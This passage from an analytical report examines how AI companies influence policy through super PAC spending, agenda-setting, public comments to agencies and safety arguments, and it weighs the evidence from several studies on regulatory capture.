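Helping a candidate win does not guarantee the candidate's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters much more than the industry's money.

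Campaign money could still affect policy without changing any election, if lawmakers avoid the subject of AI for fear of attack ads. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers in this way. Fairshake may have worked this way too. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that there was little evidence Fairshake had swung elections in 2024 and that its influence was mostly marketing.

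### The New York primary

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for a House seat in Manhattan. The group's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent about $8 million against him before the June primary, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss.

His loss is weak evidence that AI money wins elections, because the network that supported him spent almost twice as much as the one that opposed him. Attack ads may work better than supportive ones, or voters may have preferred his opponent for reasons unrelated to AI, and we can't tell which from a single race.

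Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again.

In October, Bores criticized Anthropic's draft bill as weaker than existing state law, four months after a network that Anthropic helped fund had spent millions on his campaign. He had sponsored the RAISE Act before any of that money arrived. Similarly, Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 before Public First helped him win a House seat. When donors choose politicians who already agree with them, later votes in the donors' favor are poor evidence that the money changed anyone's mind.

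### What experts named as channels of influence

Spending records leave out influence that doesn't require payments to lobbyists or campaigns. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts to cover more of it, because most information about industry influence isn't public. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two researchers independently classified the answers and rarely disagreed.

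| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies affect which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and take part in policymaking directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers and think tanks that policymakers rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
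| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers defer to people with prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

Lobbying and campaign records mostly cover advocacy, so they provide little evidence about agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts named most often. Agenda-setting can also cost companies little money, as when Altman's 2023 testimony in Washington put licensing on the agenda for little more than the cost of travel.

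The numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how strongly it affects policy. An expert who sees "agenda-setting" on a list may well agree that companies do it, since almost any public statement counts as agenda-setting. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked at a company that develops general-purpose models. This avoided answers that defended an employer, but it also excluded the people who know most about what companies do in private.

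Wei and colleagues also warn that some companies accuse others of capture because it serves their own interests. The warning applies to investors who called SB 1047 a ploy by market leaders while wanting lighter rules themselves.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger count. It lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, drawn from earlier research and media reports and grouped into five categories. It finds 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, or about 2.5 per article.

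Two categories came up most often. "Discourse & Epistemic Influence" concerns how companies frame the debate, and "Elusion of law" covers breaking or stretching laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labor. The researchers also recorded the arguments people used to justify these actions. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires a lighter touch. OpenAI made the last argument when it warned that the AI race would be over if Chinese developers had more data than American ones.

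Birhane and colleagues think governments should treat the situation as an emergency, but their numbers don't measure how common capture is. They chose the articles, and journalists mostly write about conflicts and scandals and rarely report that officials ignored a lobbyist. If half of a sample covered copyright lawsuits, "Elusion of law" would rank high even if such behavior were a small part of what companies do.

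The check is also partly circular. The researchers used media reports to help write the list, so it is unsurprising that the list fits other media reports. Some of the instances are also disputed. When a company argues that training on copyrighted books is fair use, Birhane and colleagues may count this as a contentious reading of the law, but a court could agree with the company.

The study helps show which arguments to look out for. Like the interviews, it also found that companies often influence policy by framing the issue. Their agreement is some evidence for this finding because the methods are so different, although the experts had probably read similar news stories.

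### Who brings evidence to regulators

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that people include in public comments to federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that 10 agencies had issued. They removed very short comments, near-identical copies and other unusable files, leaving 2,664.

They used a language model to find citations. On a set of hand-marked comments, it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type. They also estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length.

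| Commenter | Estimated citations |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade group or coalition | 6.7 |
| Company | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which mostly cited websites. These results don't fit Wagner's account of information capture. Tran and colleagues also noted that how rarely companies cited research is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

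But companies may have a bigger advantage than the table suggests, for three reasons. First, frontier developers have unpublished knowledge that others lack, such as test results for an unreleased model, and they can state it in a comment without citing anything. Second, the estimates hold comment length constant, while Wagner worried about the total volume of material, and companies wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group. Third, trade groups cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as companies did, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to their trade groups.

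The researchers expected companies to cite their own work more than others do, but found no reliable difference. Most self-citations came from a few organizations of several kinds. When companies cited themselves, 64% of the sources had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities, though this comparison includes only 117 citations by companies.

### Do agencies listen?

Tran and colleagues review earlier research on American rulemaking, which reached conflicting conclusions about how often officials act on the evidence they are given. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later research by Yackee and colleagues, using more data, found that businesses did have disproportionate influence and that agencies respond to both the number of comments and their content. In a survey, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency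 said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which large companies can easily afford to write.

A study by Love covered 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit. Counting those citations as influence would therefore overstate it. Studies comparing large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak links at best.

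Most research on company influence over policy covers subjects other than AI, and AI policy may work differently. Most of the binding American rules for frontier models come from state legislatures, and the White House has acted through orders and private meetings. Unlike an agency writing a rule, neither has to collect and answer public comments.

### Safety arguments against regulation

According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms. A company might publish its own tests, describe them as the best available science and suggest that officials rely on them. Regulation would then seem less urgent, and the company would have helped decide what counts as safe.

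Parts of this pattern appear in the cases from 2023 to 2026. The White House Accord lets each company choose its outside evaluator, and California's SB 53 lets each developer decide how strict its safety plan is. Under both, companies that already had safety practices could largely keep them.

Companies can also use safety claims to argue for stricter rules. Anthropic, for example, cited its Mythos model's hacking ability when it argued for a power to block dangerous models. It therefore matters which policy a safety argument supports. A test that a company designs for itself is most suspect when the company offers it as a substitute for outside checks.

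### Separating influence from agreement and expertise

When a government does what a company asked, there are at least three possible explanations. Officials may have already agreed with the company. The company may have given them accurate information that rightly changed their minds. Or the company may have pulled policy away from the public interest, which is called capture. Matches between requests and outcomes, like those in the 2025 AI Action Plan and the EU's Digital Omnibus, are consistent with all three.

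Researchers could begin to identify agreement by listing every request, including the failures, and noting what officials wanted beforehand. These figures are invented:

| | Requests that officials already favored | Other requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 of 20 adopted (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| Civil society groups | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |

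Overall, companies succeed more than twice as often because they ask for more things that officials already wanted. Once officials' existing views are taken into account, the two groups do about equally well.

However, if companies had helped to form those views a year earlier, this method would count their influence as agreement. It would therefore miss agenda-setting, the channel that experts named most often. To detect it, researchers would need records of officials' positions from before companies first approached them, but many officials had no views on frontier AI before then.

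Dated drafts can show whether a policy changed after a company asked for the change. The amendments to SB 1047 came within weeks of Anthropic's letter, and two changes in the EU's Code of Practice followed specific requests from Google and Microsoft. This timing makes it more likely that the companies caused the changes, but it is not evidence that the changes were bad for the public.

To tell whether a policy change reflects a company's expertise or capture, researchers could give the company's information to specialists with no stake in the outcome and ask whether they would have made the same change. They could also check companies' predictions, such as a claim that yearly audits would be unworkable, which can be tested in Illinois from 2028. If a company that made this claim passes the audits easily, it was either mistaken or exaggerating.

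Private documents would help researchers most because Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires evidence of intent. Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's memo with its officials' emails only because Anthropic sued, and outsiders know about OpenAI's 2022 white paper because TIME published it.

Influence is hardest to detect when it keeps a bill from being introduced. Researchers could compare lawmakers who faced a credible threat from the super PACs with others from similar districts, to see which group sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025, when Leading the Future began. They will be able to make a similar comparison for the winners Leading the Future supported, using votes in the new Congress, as long as they also record what each winner said about AI before the group began spending to support them.
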